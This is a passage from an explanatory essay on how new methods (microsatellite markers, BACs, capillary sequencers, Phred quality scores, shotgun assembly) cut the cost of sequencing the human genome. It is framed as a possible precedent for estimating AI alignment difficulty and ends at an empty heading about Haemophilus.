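# Method changes that cut the cost of sequencing the human genome, and what they imply for estimates of AI alignment difficulty

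## How a genome is sequenced, and what the project was expected to cost

The Human Genome Project, an international research effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the American part, with an expected budget of about $3 billion over 15 years. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and other countries did the rest. When the planners set that budget, nobody could sequence a genome of human size at a tolerable price, and the methods changed several times during the project. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the NIH branch that managed the work, the United States spent about $2.7 billion over about 13 years.

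Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how difficult this is, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet and they disagree about whether methods that work on present systems will carry over. The genome project is a possible precedent, since it was a large technical task that was beyond the methods of its day until those methods improved. How useful the precedent is depends first on what the planners expected. If they had already counted on cheaper methods, the arrival of those methods is poor evidence that experts overestimate how hard things are.

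### Reading a stretch of DNA

A genome is all the DNA in the nucleus of a cell. DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The order of the letters carries the biological information, and sequencing DNA means determining that order. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each person has two copies, one from each parent, but the project aimed to produce a single reference sequence from the DNA of several people.

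The project's laboratories sequenced DNA with a method that Frederick Sanger and his colleagues in Cambridge, England, published in 1977. DNA has two strands, on which A always faces T and G always faces C, so an enzyme can build a new strand along an old one. *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), the National Research Council study that shaped the American plan, describes roughly the following procedure. A technician takes many identical copies of the unknown strand and adds the enzyme, a short starter piece that fixes where copying begins, a good supply of all four letters, and a little of an altered version of one letter, say A. The enzyme can attach an altered A to the growing strand, but it can attach nothing after it. Because the altered letter is scarce, only a few strands stop at any particular A, and the tube ends up with strands ending at each A in the sequence. The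 technician does the same for C, G and T in three more tubes.

The technician then runs the four mixtures side by side through a gel, in which an electric field pulls short fragments along faster than long ones. The gel can separate fragments that differ in length by a single letter. If the new strand begins TGCAAT, the T tube will hold fragments one and six letters long, the G tube a fragment of two letters, the C tube a fragment of three, and the A tube fragments of four and five. The technician reads the sequence by going from the shortest fragment to the longest and noting which tube each came from.

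Each such reaction produces a read, a short stretch of known letters. In 1988 a read was at most 250 to 500 letters long, because a gel could resolve no more than that. The work was also slow. Technicians attached radioactive tags to the fragments and exposed the gel to X-ray film, then an experienced person interpreted the ladder of bands and entered the letters into a computer. Some laboratories had begun to replace the tags with fluorescent dyes, and machines that sort the fragments in thin capillary tubes came a decade later.

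### Putting the reads in order

A read of 500 letters is one six-millionth of the genome, and it does not show where on the chromosomes it belongs. Laboratories therefore break many copies of the same DNA in different places, so that the fragments overlap. If the end of one read matches the start of another over a long enough stretch, the two probably came from overlapping parts of the genome, and a computer can join them. Biologists call this shotgun sequencing.

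For the reads to overlap, the laboratory must read the same DNA many times. Coverage is the average number of times it reads each letter. If reads fall at random and the coverage is *c*, the chance that any given letter is never read is e to the power −*c*. Threefold coverage therefore misses about 5 percent of the letters, or roughly 7,500 in a piece of DNA 150,000 letters long. Tenfold coverage misses about 0.005 percent, or roughly seven letters in the same piece.

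The National Research Council's committee used much the same figures. It put purely random sequencing at about tenfold coverage, and methods that track the position of each fragment beforehand at about threefold, with more time at the bench as the cost of the saving. A laboratory could also mix the two, reading at random up to threefold coverage and then going after the missing pieces deliberately. For the whole human genome, threefold coverage comes to between 18 and 36 million reads of the length then possible, and tenfold coverage to between 60 and 120 million. (The committee wrote of hundreds of millions of reads at threefold coverage, which does not follow from its own figures.)

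Overlaps can also mislead, because human DNA is full of repeats, sequences that occur in many near-identical copies. Two reads may therefore match even though they come from different chromosomes. The committee assumed that nobody would start on a large genome with many repeats by sequencing short random fragments of the whole, because that would produce short stretches of sequence with millions of gaps between them.

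The project's first goal was a map, an ordered set of landmarks or DNA pieces that shows where each one lies on a chromosome. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins and Fink, 1995), written while Francis Collins directed the NIH genome centre, compares the landmarks to towns on a road. A spot on Interstate 10, which runs from Florida to California, is hard to find if only Jacksonville and Los Angeles are marked, and much easier to find if one knows that it lies between San Antonio and El Paso. The article describes two kinds of map. Geneticists make a genetic map by tracking which bits of DNA family members inherit together, and use it to narrow a gene's location to a region. A physical map consists of actual pieces of DNA, copied in bacteria or yeast, put in order and kept in a freezer for researchers to use. A laboratory can then sequence one piece at a time, and a piece of 150,000 letters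 is far easier to assemble than a genome of 3 billion.

By NHGRI's definitions, a draft sequence covers about 90 percent of the genome at about 99.9 percent accuracy, or about one wrong letter in a thousand, and a finished sequence covers more than 95 percent at about 99.99 percent accuracy, or about one wrong letter in ten thousand. Turning a draft into a finished sequence takes a lot of skilled labour, because people have to close the gaps and resolve the doubtful stretches.

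In 1988 the committee was ready to accept an error rate of 0.1 percent, which later counted as draft accuracy. It reported that the best laboratories reached 0.02 percent and that most careful workers did not. NIH later required one error in ten thousand letters, or 0.01 percent, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio's history of the institute's cost records. A dollar per letter in 1988 could therefore buy a less accurate sequence than the project eventually delivered, so comparing early and late prices directly will, if anything, understate the improvement.

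### How the estimate grew

The cost estimate rose at first. The idea of sequencing the human genome came out of a fundraising effort at the University of California in 1984, which led to a workshop in 1985. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the expected cost at that point was about $100 million over ten to twenty years. That is a little over three cents per letter. Over further workshops in 1985 and 1986, the expected cost per year rose from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions, and the expected labour rose from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands.

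In the spring of 1987 an advisory committee recommended that DOE start with $40 million in fiscal 1989 and increase to $200 million a year over five years. In 1988 the National Research Council's committee also recommended $200 million a year, for 15 years, which gives the familiar total of $3 billion. Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* reported in February 1988 that the two agencies were then spending about $30 million a year combined, and that the panel defended the proposed spending as adding only 3 percent to federal funding for biological research.

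So the estimate rose thirtyfold between 1985 and 1988. This was partly because planners understood the work better and partly because the task had grown, since the 1988 plan also included maps, the genomes of other species, new instruments, and central stores for data and DNA. The two estimates cover somewhat different work, so no sound argument can rest on the ratio between them.

The $3 billion figure is often said to come from multiplying 3 billion letters by a dollar. Wetterstrand and LoTempio trace the project's budget to a cost of $1 to $2 per letter, and the committee did make that calculation. It found that a skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory could produce 50,000 to 100,000 letters of finished sequence a year, at a cost of about $100,000 for salary, supplies and overhead, or $1 to $2 per letter. At the faster rate, which the committee said no laboratory had yet sustained,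 the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee added that the genomes of other species, which were needed to interpret the human one, would bring the total to about 6 billion letters and $6 billion. It gave no totals for the slower rate, which would double the person-years and the cost.

| Letters to sequence | Labour at 100,000 letters per worker per year | Cost at $1 per letter | Cost at $2 per letter |
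|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome only (3 billion) | 30,000 person-years | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| With other species (6 billion) | 60,000 person-years | $6 billion | $12 billion |

The committee's recommended budget comes from a separate calculation in a different chapter, which adds three items to reach $200 million a year. About 1,200 people at $100,000 each come to $120 million, buildings and equipment add $55 million, and the DNA store, data centre, quality control and advisory board add $25 million. This calculation doesn't use a price per letter. Both calculations lead to $3 billion, so they are easy to confuse, but the per-letter figure is the price of sequencing one genome by the methods of 1988, while the budget is the price of running a research programme of a certain size for 15 years.

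### The improvement in the plan

The planned staff could not have sequenced the human genome with the methods of 1988, so the $3 billion forecast assumed better ones. The committee expected the staff to grow from about 1,200 to perhaps 1,500, which makes between 18,000 and 22,500 person-years over 15 years. If all of these people had sequenced DNA full time at the best rate of 1988, and nobody had made a map, written software or built an instrument, they would have produced between 1.8 and 2.25 billion letters. That is 60 to 75 percent of the human genome, and nothing of any other species.

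The committee said as much in its funding scenario, which divided the project into three five-year periods. In each period the laboratories would take on mapping and sequencing five times as complex as in the one before, at constant cost, so the technology would be 25 times as productive in the last period as in the first. Applying that factor to the price of a letter lowers it from $1 to $2 to between four and eight cents, and the price of 3 billion letters to between $120 million and $240 million. This conversion is only approximate, because the committee named no such price and complexity is a vaguer quantity than cost. But it fits the committee's other target, a capacity of 1 billion letters a year by 2000. At 1988 prices that capacity would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion a year, five to ten times the annual budget. At four to eight cents a letter it would have cost $40 million to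 $80 million a year, which the budget could cover.

The eventual price was close to what the committee had hoped for. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, by Mark Guyer, Kris Wetterstrand and Jane Peterson, puts the final cost at under nine cents per finished letter. From the committee's starting price of $1 to $2, that is a fall of at least 11 to 22 times, before adjusting for inflation. The paper describes the reduction as at least five orders of magnitude, but that would require a starting price of about $9,000 per letter, which nothing in the 1988 figures supports.

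The committee also planned the work to give that hope a chance. Its members considered starting large-scale sequencing at once in one or a few big centres, but rejected this because the existing methods were too slow and too expensive. They also rejected leaving the matter to the ordinary course of science, because they expected that the full sequence would then take more than 20 years, if it arrived at all. They chose to fund better technology and have laboratories practise on pilot projects of about a million letters. Even these were ambitious, since the longest continuous piece of human DNA yet sequenced was 150,000 letters by the committee's count, and only 67,000 by the later count in NIH and DOE's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). The committee wanted a special grant programme for projects that could increase the scale or efficiency of mapping or sequencing in steps of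 five to ten times. Proposals to isolate a single interesting gene by standard methods would need funding from elsewhere.

Mapping came first for a related reason. Existing methods were good enough to make a detailed genetic map and to begin on the physical ones. Biologists could use the maps whether or not a sequence followed, and sequencing methods could improve in the meantime. NIH and DOE kept this order in their joint plan, along with the budget of about $200 million a year. They also restated the condition that the project would sequence the whole genome only if somebody developed methods that made the cost reasonable. Under this plan, the United States could have ended up with maps but no complete sequence.

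Existing prototypes gave the committee some reason for confidence. Groups at the California Institute of Technology and DuPont had labeled the fragments for each of the four letters with a different fluorescent dye, so that one gel lane could replace four and a laser could read it without film. The immediate aim was a commercial instrument that would handle 15,000 letters a day. A Japanese consortium that included Hitachi, Fuji and Seiko was building a robotic production line and aimed to sequence a million letters a day for about 20 cents each, excluding the substantial cost of preparing the DNA. George Church at Harvard was working on a way to run 40 or more samples through a gel as a single mixture and then read each sequence in turn.

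The committee acknowledged that none of these settled the matter. Experts disagreed about which approach would win, and about whether the gain would come from scaling up the prototypes or from something entirely new. Sequencing is a chain of steps, so a large gain at one step rarely produces a comparable gain overall. Most of the time in a sequencing project went into obtaining, cutting up and copying the DNA before the sequencing reactions started, and nobody had automated this work. The committee called two successive fivefold increases "an ambitious undertaking" and said they would need a major effort.

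Costs fell only modestly in the first years. By 1995, at the end of the first five-year plan, Collins and Fink reported a cost of about 50 cents per letter. That was between a quarter and a half of the 1988 cost, short of even the first fivefold reduction. The savings had come from refining existing methods. Collins and Fink thought that further improvements, together with entirely new approaches, would let researchers complete the human sequence "perhaps before the year 2005".

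## New genetic markers and capillary sequencing machines

By 1995 the project's geneticists had replaced the landmarks they used to map the genome with a new kind of genetic marker. In the late 1990s the sequencing centres replaced flat gels with capillary machines, which sort DNA in thin tubes. Neither change altered the order of the public plan, which was to map the genome and then sequence it piece by piece.

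### Markers for the genetic map

Geneticists build a genetic map from markers, places where people's DNA differs in a way that a laboratory can detect. When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the two copies of each chromosome swap segments, so a child receives a mixture of each parent's two copies. The closer together two places lie, the less often a swap separates them. Two places are one centimorgan apart if a swap separates them in one egg or sperm cell out of 100, and in human DNA a centimorgan is very roughly a million letters. If a disease nearly always passes from parent to child along with a marker, the gene responsible must lie near that marker.

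*Construction of a Genetic Linkage Map in Man* (Botstein, White and colleagues, 1980) proposed a way to find markers throughout the genome. Certain bacterial enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. If one person has a different letter at such a site, the enzyme does not cut there, and that person has one long fragment where other people have two short ones. To see the difference, a technician cuts the DNA with the enzyme, sorts the fragments by length on a gel, transfers them to a membrane, and adds a probe, a labelled piece of DNA that sticks only to the matching fragment. Such a marker is called a restriction fragment length polymorphism, or RFLP. According to *History of the methodology of disease gene identification*, researchers used large families and a small set of RFLPs to locate the unknown gene for Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder.

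The first complete human map made this way appeared in 1987 and had 403 markers, according to Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*. That is one marker for every 7.4 million letters. The project's goal was one per centimorgan, which would take about 4,000 markers.

Mapping with RFLP markers was slow because each marker needs its own probe and its own round of cutting, sorting and transferring DNA. Many RFLPs also carry little information. A marker shows which of a parent's two chromosomes a child inherited only if the parent has two different versions of it, and an RFLP usually has two versions, cut and uncut. Even if the two are equally common, only half of parents have one of each. By 1991 people were asking whether the project would reach its goal. The NIH genome centre responded with a stopgap, a coarse map with a marker every 10 to 15 centimorgans,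 using only markers with many versions.

A different kind of marker, the microsatellite, soon overtook the stopgap. A microsatellite is a place where a short unit, such as the two letters CA, repeats many times in a row. Human DNA has between 50,000 and 100,000 runs of CA, most of them 15 to 30 repeats long, according to the patent *Length polymorphisms in (dC-dA)n ·(dG-dT)n sequences*. When a cell copies such a run, it sometimes slips and adds or drops a unit, so the length should vary from person to person, and two papers from 1989 confirmed that it does. *Abundant class of human DNA polymorphisms* reported different lengths at seven of eight CA runs in a comparison of published sequences, and then variation at ten runs in direct laboratory tests. *Hypervariability of simple sequences as a general source for polymorphic DNA markers* reported the same for other repeated units and in other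 species.

Both papers measured the lengths with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. The technician adds two short pieces of DNA, called primers, that match the DNA on either side of the repeat. Heating separates the strands, cooling lets the primers attach, and an enzyme copies the DNA between them. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. The technician then sorts the copies by length on a gel. If someone inherited 20 repeats from one parent and 24 from the other, their fragments differ by eight letters and the gel shows two bands.

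Microsatellites had two advantages over RFLPs, which were detected by cutting and probing DNA. To use another laboratory's microsatellite marker, a laboratory needed only the sequences of the two primers, whereas an RFLP probe was a physical sample that one laboratory had to send to another. Microsatellites also come in many lengths. If a marker has eight equally common lengths, seven out of eight parents have two different ones, compared with one in two for the best possible RFLP, so each family in a study yields more information.

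Researchers switched quickly to microsatellites. In 1991 the NIH centre circulated a list of 283 highly informative markers, 163 of them already microsatellites. In 1994 the French laboratory Généthon published a map of 2,066 microsatellites. The NIH had divided its own mapping by chromosome, but Généthon mapped the whole genome at once. Généthon then worked with three NIH-supported laboratories and another French group on a map of 5,826 markers, spaced 0.7 centimorgans apart on average. (Guyer and colleagues' breakdown by marker type adds up to 5,832.) The map beat the goal and gave researchers a better than 99 percent chance of placing a gene within a region smaller than 0.2 percent of the genome, or about 6 million letters. The NIH centre then cut its funding for genetic maps and encouraged its grantees to work on physical ones.

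So the goal went from doubtful to exceeded in about three years. The project did not have to invent the method that made this possible, because the key papers came out the year before it officially started. When the National Research Council's committee wrote its plan in 1988, it expected improvements of some kind but could not have counted on microsatellites. The evidence here is a marker count and a date, with no prices, so it shows that a new method made a doubtful goal achievable but not how much money it saved.

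### The physical map

A physical map supplies the pieces of DNA that laboratories sequence. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how the biologist John Sulston set out in 1983 to make one for a small worm, *C. elegans*. His group broke the worm's DNA into random pieces and inserted them into cosmids, carriers that bacteria copy along with their own DNA. Each bacterial colony then held many copies of one piece, called a clone. The researchers looked for clones that shared a stretch of DNA and used the overlaps to order them into longer continuous runs. Gaps remained between the runs. A group at Washington University in St. Louis had developed yeast artificial chromosomes (YACs), which carry much larger pieces in yeast cells, and these helped close the gaps. By 1989 the map was nearly finished.

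The human genome is about thirty times as long as the worm's. A cosmid holds about 40,000 letters, so it would take 75,000 to span the human genome, and several times that many for the overlaps needed to put them in order. Guyer and colleagues say this made cosmids impractical for the whole genome. A YAC can hold up to 2 million letters, according to *Recent Advances in Strategies for the Cloning of Natural Product Biosynthetic Gene*, so 1,500 of the largest would span the genome.

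YACs had served the worm mappers well as bridges between cosmids, but they caused serious trouble for the human mappers, who relied on them more heavily. Some YACs lost parts of the human DNA as the yeast grew, which left gaps in any sequence made from them. Others joined DNA from unrelated parts of the genome, so a mapper who trusted a clone combining pieces of chromosomes 3 and 11 would place those regions side by side. Researchers therefore had to check each clone carefully. Some regions, including the ends of chromosomes and stretches full of repeats, would not grow in any carrier then available.

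PCR did help with one part of this work. In 1989 Maynard Olson, one of the geneticists behind YACs, and his colleagues proposed using sequence-tagged sites as landmarks. Each site is a short stretch of DNA that occurs only once in the genome and that PCR can detect. Two clones that contain the same site must overlap, whichever laboratory made them and whatever technique it used. Many researchers were sceptical, but the project soon adopted the idea and set a goal of one site every 100,000 letters, or about 30,000 sites. This gave the physical mappers a common set of landmarks, much as microsatellites did for the genetic mappers. The sites could not repair a clone that had lost or scrambled its DNA.

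The project eventually settled for smaller pieces. Bacterial artificial chromosomes (BACs) carry a few hundred thousand letters at most, and *A pair of new BAC and BIBAC vectors* credits them with overcoming many of the faults of YACs. The bacteria keep only one or two copies per cell, which biologists think helps keep a large piece intact but also means that a culture yields little DNA. BACs became a central resource for the first human reference sequence, according to *A database of restriction maps*. Mappers gained reliability but lost much of the convenience that had made YACs attractive, because it takes 20,000 pieces of 150,000 letters to span the genome, 13 times as many as with the largest YACs.

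Meanwhile, sequencing started early. In 1994 Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were leading the worm sequencing, proposed starting large-scale sequencing of human DNA at least two or three years before NIH expected to fund it. NIH compromised by funding three-year pilot projects. Mapping fell behind sequencing even during the pilots, and the supply of mapped clones was a constant problem. Laboratories also claimed regions of the genome, which discouraged others from working there, so NIH staff had to write rules that made laboratories give up their claims if they were holding up the project.

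The bottleneck limited what cheaper sequencing could do. If one step accounts for a fifth of a project's cost and never gets cheaper, the total cannot fall more than fivefold, however cheap the other steps become. The same limit applies to time, since a fast sequencing machine sits idle without mapped clones to sequence. In 1991, a forecast for the genetic map based on the pace of RFLP work would have been too pessimistic. It would have been too optimistic to expect YACs to improve physical mapping as much as the new markers improved genetic mapping, although the use of YACs on the worm genome gave good reason to expect it.

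### From flat gels to capillaries

By the 1990s the laboratories no longer read sequences from X-ray film. *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. I. Accuracy Assessment* (Brent Ewing and colleagues, 1998) describes the automated procedure that had replaced film. The chemistry was still Sanger's, but the fluorescent dyes that some laboratories were trying in 1988 had become standard, and the fragments for all four letters now ran in one lane of the gel. In one version, the dye is attached to the altered letter itself, so the reactions for all four letters can take place in a single tube.

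To separate the fragments, a technician poured a thin layer of gel between two glass plates, let it set, and loaded the samples into a row of slots along the top. Each gel held 36 or more samples. An electric field pulled the fragments down the gel, and the shortest reached the bottom first. A laser scanned back and forth across the gel there, making each dye glow, while detectors recorded the light at four wavelengths. After several hours the machine had built an image of the gel, with a ladder of coloured bands in each lane.

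A computer turned the image into letters in four steps. First it worked out where each lane ran. It then added up the signal across the width of the lane, which gave four curves, one per letter, with a peak wherever a group of fragments had passed. Next it removed noise from the curves and corrected for the dyes, which slightly change the speed of the fragments. In the last step, base-calling, it identified the letter each peak stood for.

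Errors could arise at each step. Lanes on a slab of gel have no walls between them, so if the software drifted from one lane into the next, it joined two unrelated sequences into one false read. The first 50 or so peaks were noisy. Peaks toward the end of a read ran together, because fragments of 700 and 701 letters differ far less in relative length than fragments of 70 and 71, and because the fragments had had more time to spread out. Some fragments also folded back on themselves and travelled too fast, so their peaks landed on top of others.

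A capillary sequencer runs each sample in its own tube, about as thin as a hair. The machine fills the tubes with a fresh gel-like liquid before each run and applies a voltage to draw in the samples from a plastic plate, so nobody has to pour a slab or load samples by hand. A thin tube also sheds heat much better than a slab, so the machine can use a stronger electric field without overheating the gel, and the fragments finish sooner. It can run one batch after another, and a technician can leave it alone for much of the day. Because each sample stays in its own tube, the computer no longer has to locate the lanes.

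The rest of the procedure hardly changed. The enzyme, the altered letters and the dyes worked as before, a laser still read the colours, and software still converted peaks to letters. The reads did not become much longer. According to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the machines of this period could approach 1,000 letters per read, but the centres settled on about 500 as the best compromise between cost and usefulness. Capillaries instead increased the number of reads each worker could produce. Covering 3 billion letters six times with 500-letter reads takes 36 million reads, which would fill a million gels at 36 samples per gel.

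Adam Felsenfeld and Kris Wetterstrand, who worked on the sequencing programme at the NIH institute, attribute much of the project's later output to the capillary machines. In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, they recall that the centres began with flat gels but eventually produced the vast majority of the data on capillaries, which gave more and better sequence at a lower price. Anyone could buy the machines, and Celera, the company competing with the public project to sequence the genome, used them too.

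### Quality scores

Faster machines produce more data to check. Until the late 1990s people still inspected much of the data by eye, and Ewing and colleagues argued in 1998 that the project would miss its 2005 target unless software largely took over this work. Their program, Phred, made 39 to 52 percent fewer base-calling errors, depending on the test data, than the standard software from ABI, the manufacturer of the machines. The tests used reads from flat gels, so this improvement did not come from the switch to capillaries.

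Phred also estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong. *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities* (Ewing and Green, 1998) defines a letter's quality score *q* as −10 × log₁₀(*p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the letter is wrong. A letter with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong has a score of 20, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a score of 30, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance has a score of 40.

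Phred has to estimate *p* without knowing the true sequence. To work out how, Ewing and Green used reads of mammalian and worm DNA whose sequence was already known, so they could see which letters Phred had got wrong. For each letter they measured four features of the nearby curve. One was how evenly spaced the surrounding peaks were. Two compared the largest peak Phred had ignored with the smallest one it had accepted, over a wide window and over a narrow one. The last was the distance to the nearest place where peaks ran together. They then searched millions of combinations of cut-off values for those that picked out the letters with the fewest errors, and stored the results in a table of about 2,000 lines. For a new read, Phred measures the same features and looks up the score.

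An estimate of this kind can be correct on average and still be useless. In Ewing and Green's example, a million letters contain 10,000 errors. A program that gives every letter a one percent chance of being wrong gets the total right. A better program might divide the letters into two equal groups, one with 9,000 errors and one with 1,000, and give the letters in each group a 1.8 percent or 0.2 percent chance of being wrong. Its total is also right, but it is much more useful because it shows where the errors probably are. Ewing and Green designed their method to be best at identifying the most accurate letters, because these determine the final sequence.

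The scores helped at several later steps. If two reads matched almost perfectly but disagreed at a few letters with high scores, the disagreements were probably real, and the reads came from different copies of a repeat. If the scores were low, the disagreements were probably errors, and the computer could join the reads. When several reads disagreed about a letter, the computer could use the one with the higher score. People finishing a sequence could see which stretches needed more data and leave the rest alone.

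NHGRI, as the NIH centre was later called, also used the scores in its figures for the cost of sequencing. These count only letters with a score of at least 20, so a centre could not appear cheaper by producing worse data. A score of 20 means a one percent chance that the letter is wrong, but covering the genome several times corrects most of these errors. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put the remaining error at about one letter in 10,000 when reads of this quality cover the genome six times. That is plausible, because at sixfold coverage about 1.5 percent of letters appear in only one read, and if one in a hundred of those is wrong, they contribute about 1.5 errors per 10,000 letters.

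### Method and money

NHGRI's sequencing budget grew as the new machines arrived, from $23.3 million in 1996 to $199.3 million in 2002, without adjusting for inflation. (The amounts that Wetterstrand and LoTempio list for each centre add up to $193.6 million for 2002.) By the same lists, the largest annual increase was from about $71 million in 1998 to $130 million in 1999. Most of the growth from 1996 to 2002 went to the three centres with the largest budgets in 2002, whose share of the total rose from 51 percent to 87 percent.

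More money buys more sequence even if the price per letter stays the same. It can also lower the price, because a large centre can buy chemicals in bulk, keep its machines busy and spread its fixed costs over more reads. At least four things therefore helped the project between 1995 and 2001: capillaries, better software, bigger budgets and larger centres. NHGRI began collecting regular cost reports only in October 2001, after the centres had switched to capillaries. No consistent price series covers the switch, so these reports can't be used to work out how much the capillaries saved.

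For the years that followed, the reports give the cost of a million letters of raw sequence. NHGRI calculates a cost per genome from this by assuming a genome of 3 billion letters and sixfold coverage, or 18 billion letters in all. The result is the price of a standard quantity of sequence. Nobody was paying this amount for a human genome, because the centres were then working mostly on other species.

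| Date of report | Cost per million letters | Cost per genome | Sum of the centres' budgets for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95.3 million | $190 million |
| September 2002 | $3,414 | $61.4 million | $194 million |
| October 2003 | $2,231 | $40.2 million | $164 million |
| April 2004 | $1,136 | $20.4 million | $163 million |
| April 2005 | $898 | $16.2 million | $147 million |
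| April 2006 | $652 | $11.7 million | $133 million |
| July 2007 | $496 | $8.9 million | $124 million |

The price fell by a factor of almost 11 in just under six years, or by about a third each year. The budget shrank by about a third over the same period, so bigger budgets cannot explain the fall. The centres' output grew from about 16 billion letters in the six months to March 2002 to about 30 billion in the three months to July 2007.

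A change of method as large as the move from slabs to tubes cannot explain the decline either. All the figures up to October 2007 come from Sanger sequencing on capillary machines, and the machines that replaced them do not appear in the record until 2008. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute part of the decline to large centres working more efficiently and to many small improvements, such as better sample preparation and using less of the chemicals. Refinement had cut the price of a letter only by a factor of two to four between 1988 and 1995, but it achieved much more once capillary machines and large centres were in place.

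The cost halved in the six months between October 2003 and April 2004. It had been falling by about 34 percent a year before that, and it fell by about 23 percent a year afterwards. NHGRI changed its accounting at around the same time. The centres' earlier reports included spending on new technology and software, while those for the period that began in 2004 gave "production only" costs, which left out the more radical kinds of development. Some of the halving may therefore reflect a change in what counted as a cost. Excluding those six months, the cost fell by a factor of between five and six over the rest of the period, or about 27 percent a year.

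The accounts also exclude expenses such as mapping clones, assembling reads into a whole genome and, in the later reports, finishing a sequence. The curve therefore shows the cost of the step that improved most and omits the physical mapping that held up the pilot projects. As a rough check, dividing each year's whole budget by the number of letters the centres produced gives about $4,700 per million letters for 2002 and about $1,000 for 2007, a little under a fivefold fall. The published cost fell almost sevenfold over roughly the same years.

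## Whole-genome shotgun assembly

Because mapped clones were in short supply, some researchers asked whether the project needed a map at all. With whole-genome shotgun sequencing, a laboratory could break the genome into random fragments, read the ends of tens of millions of them, and have a computer work out the order. Celera adopted this method for the human genome. The public project stayed with its plan of mapping clones and sequencing them one at a time, called hierarchical shotgun sequencing.

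The public project sequenced the human genome one clone at a time. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), who each headed a public laboratory, say so in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. Celera's scientists disagreed with them about much else, but in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002) also described the public data as clones that the centres had sequenced individually. Guyer and colleagues' history says the project's sequencers switched to whole-genome shotgun, which is wrong for the human genome but closer to the truth for the mouse.

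### From fragments to scaffolds

The laboratory sorts the random fragments by length, copies them in bacteria, and reads about 500 letters from each end of each fragment, leaving the middle of long fragments unread. The two end reads, which biologists call a mate pair, point towards each other and lie an approximately known distance apart. The distance is approximate because real fragments typically differ from their intended length by 10 to 20 percent, according to *Improving Phrap-Based Assembly of the Rat Using “Reliable” Overlaps*. Celera used fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters.

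The computer then looks for reads that overlap. Celera's 27 million reads make about 365 trillion possible pairs, too many to compare letter by letter. Assembly programs therefore list the short sequences in each read and compare only reads that have one in common. Because reads contain errors, Celera's program accepted any overlap in which at least 94 percent of the letters agreed.

A contig is an unbroken run of overlapping reads. Gene Myers, who led the work on Celera's program, explained at a meeting in May 2000 that the program began with small stretches of sequence where the overlaps left little doubt, and put off the repeats until later. Strivens (2000) reported the talk in *Life Will Never Be the Same*.

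Mate pairs link the contigs. Suppose one end of a 10,000-letter fragment lies in contig A, 4,000 letters from A's right-hand edge, and the other end lies in contig B, 5,500 letters from B's left-hand edge. Then B comes after A, and the gap between them is about 500 letters long. If the fragment was really 11,000 letters long, the gap is 1,500, so a program needs several pairs to estimate the gap well. A set of contigs in a known order, with gaps of roughly known size, is a scaffold. The last step is to anchor each scaffold to a chromosome, which is possible if the scaffold contains a landmark, such as a sequence-tagged site, whose position is already mapped.

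Mate pairs can also resolve some repeats. Suppose a 6,000-letter sequence R occurs at two places, once between unique sequences A and B and once between C and D. No 500-letter read reaches from A to B, so the reads fit A-R-D and C-R-B just as well as the true arrangement, A-R-B and C-R-D. The program may also merge the reads from both copies into one, which loses 6,000 letters of the genome and makes the coverage there look twice as deep as elsewhere. A 10,000-letter fragment with one end in A and the other in B shows that A connects to B. If R were 60,000 letters long, even Celera's longest fragments would not cross it. In hierarchical sequencing the problem often doesn't arise, because a 150,000-letter clone may well contain only one of the copies.

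### The arithmetic of coverage

Eric Lander and Michael Waterman published the mathematics of random coverage in 1988, for the related problem of ordering clones. Under their model, random reads at coverage *c* miss a share e^(−*c*) of the letters. A gap follows a read if no other read starts within its length, which also has probability e^(−*c*), so *N* reads should leave about *N* × e^(−*c*) gaps.

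For a genome of 3 billion letters, sixfold coverage takes 36 million reads of 500 letters. The reads miss a fraction e^(−6) of the genome, about 0.25 percent or 7.4 million letters, in about 89,000 gaps averaging 83 letters each. Tenfold coverage takes 60 million reads and leaves about 2,700 gaps.

These figures assume that a program can detect an overlap of a single letter. Waterston and colleagues treated overlaps shorter than about 40 letters as unreliable. If reads must overlap by 40 letters, only 460 of the 500 letters in each read help to find its neighbour, so the exponent shrinks from *c* to 0.92*c* and the assembly has more breaks.

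| Coverage | Reads | Letters never read | Gaps | Breaks if reads must overlap by 40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 million | 55 million | 440,000 | 605,000 |
| 6 | 36 million | 7.4 million | 89,000 | 144,000 |
| 8 | 48 million | 1.0 million | 16,000 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 60 million | 140,000 | 2,700 | 6,100 |

By the formula, going from sixfold to tenfold coverage takes two-thirds more reads and removes 97 percent of the gaps. But the formula doesn't account for repeats. An overlap that lies wholly inside a repeat cannot safely join two reads, so a contig may have to stop at any repeat, however many reads there are. Real fragments also aren't quite random, because bacteria copy some stretches of DNA badly and others not at all.

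### Haemophilus, and the argument of 1997

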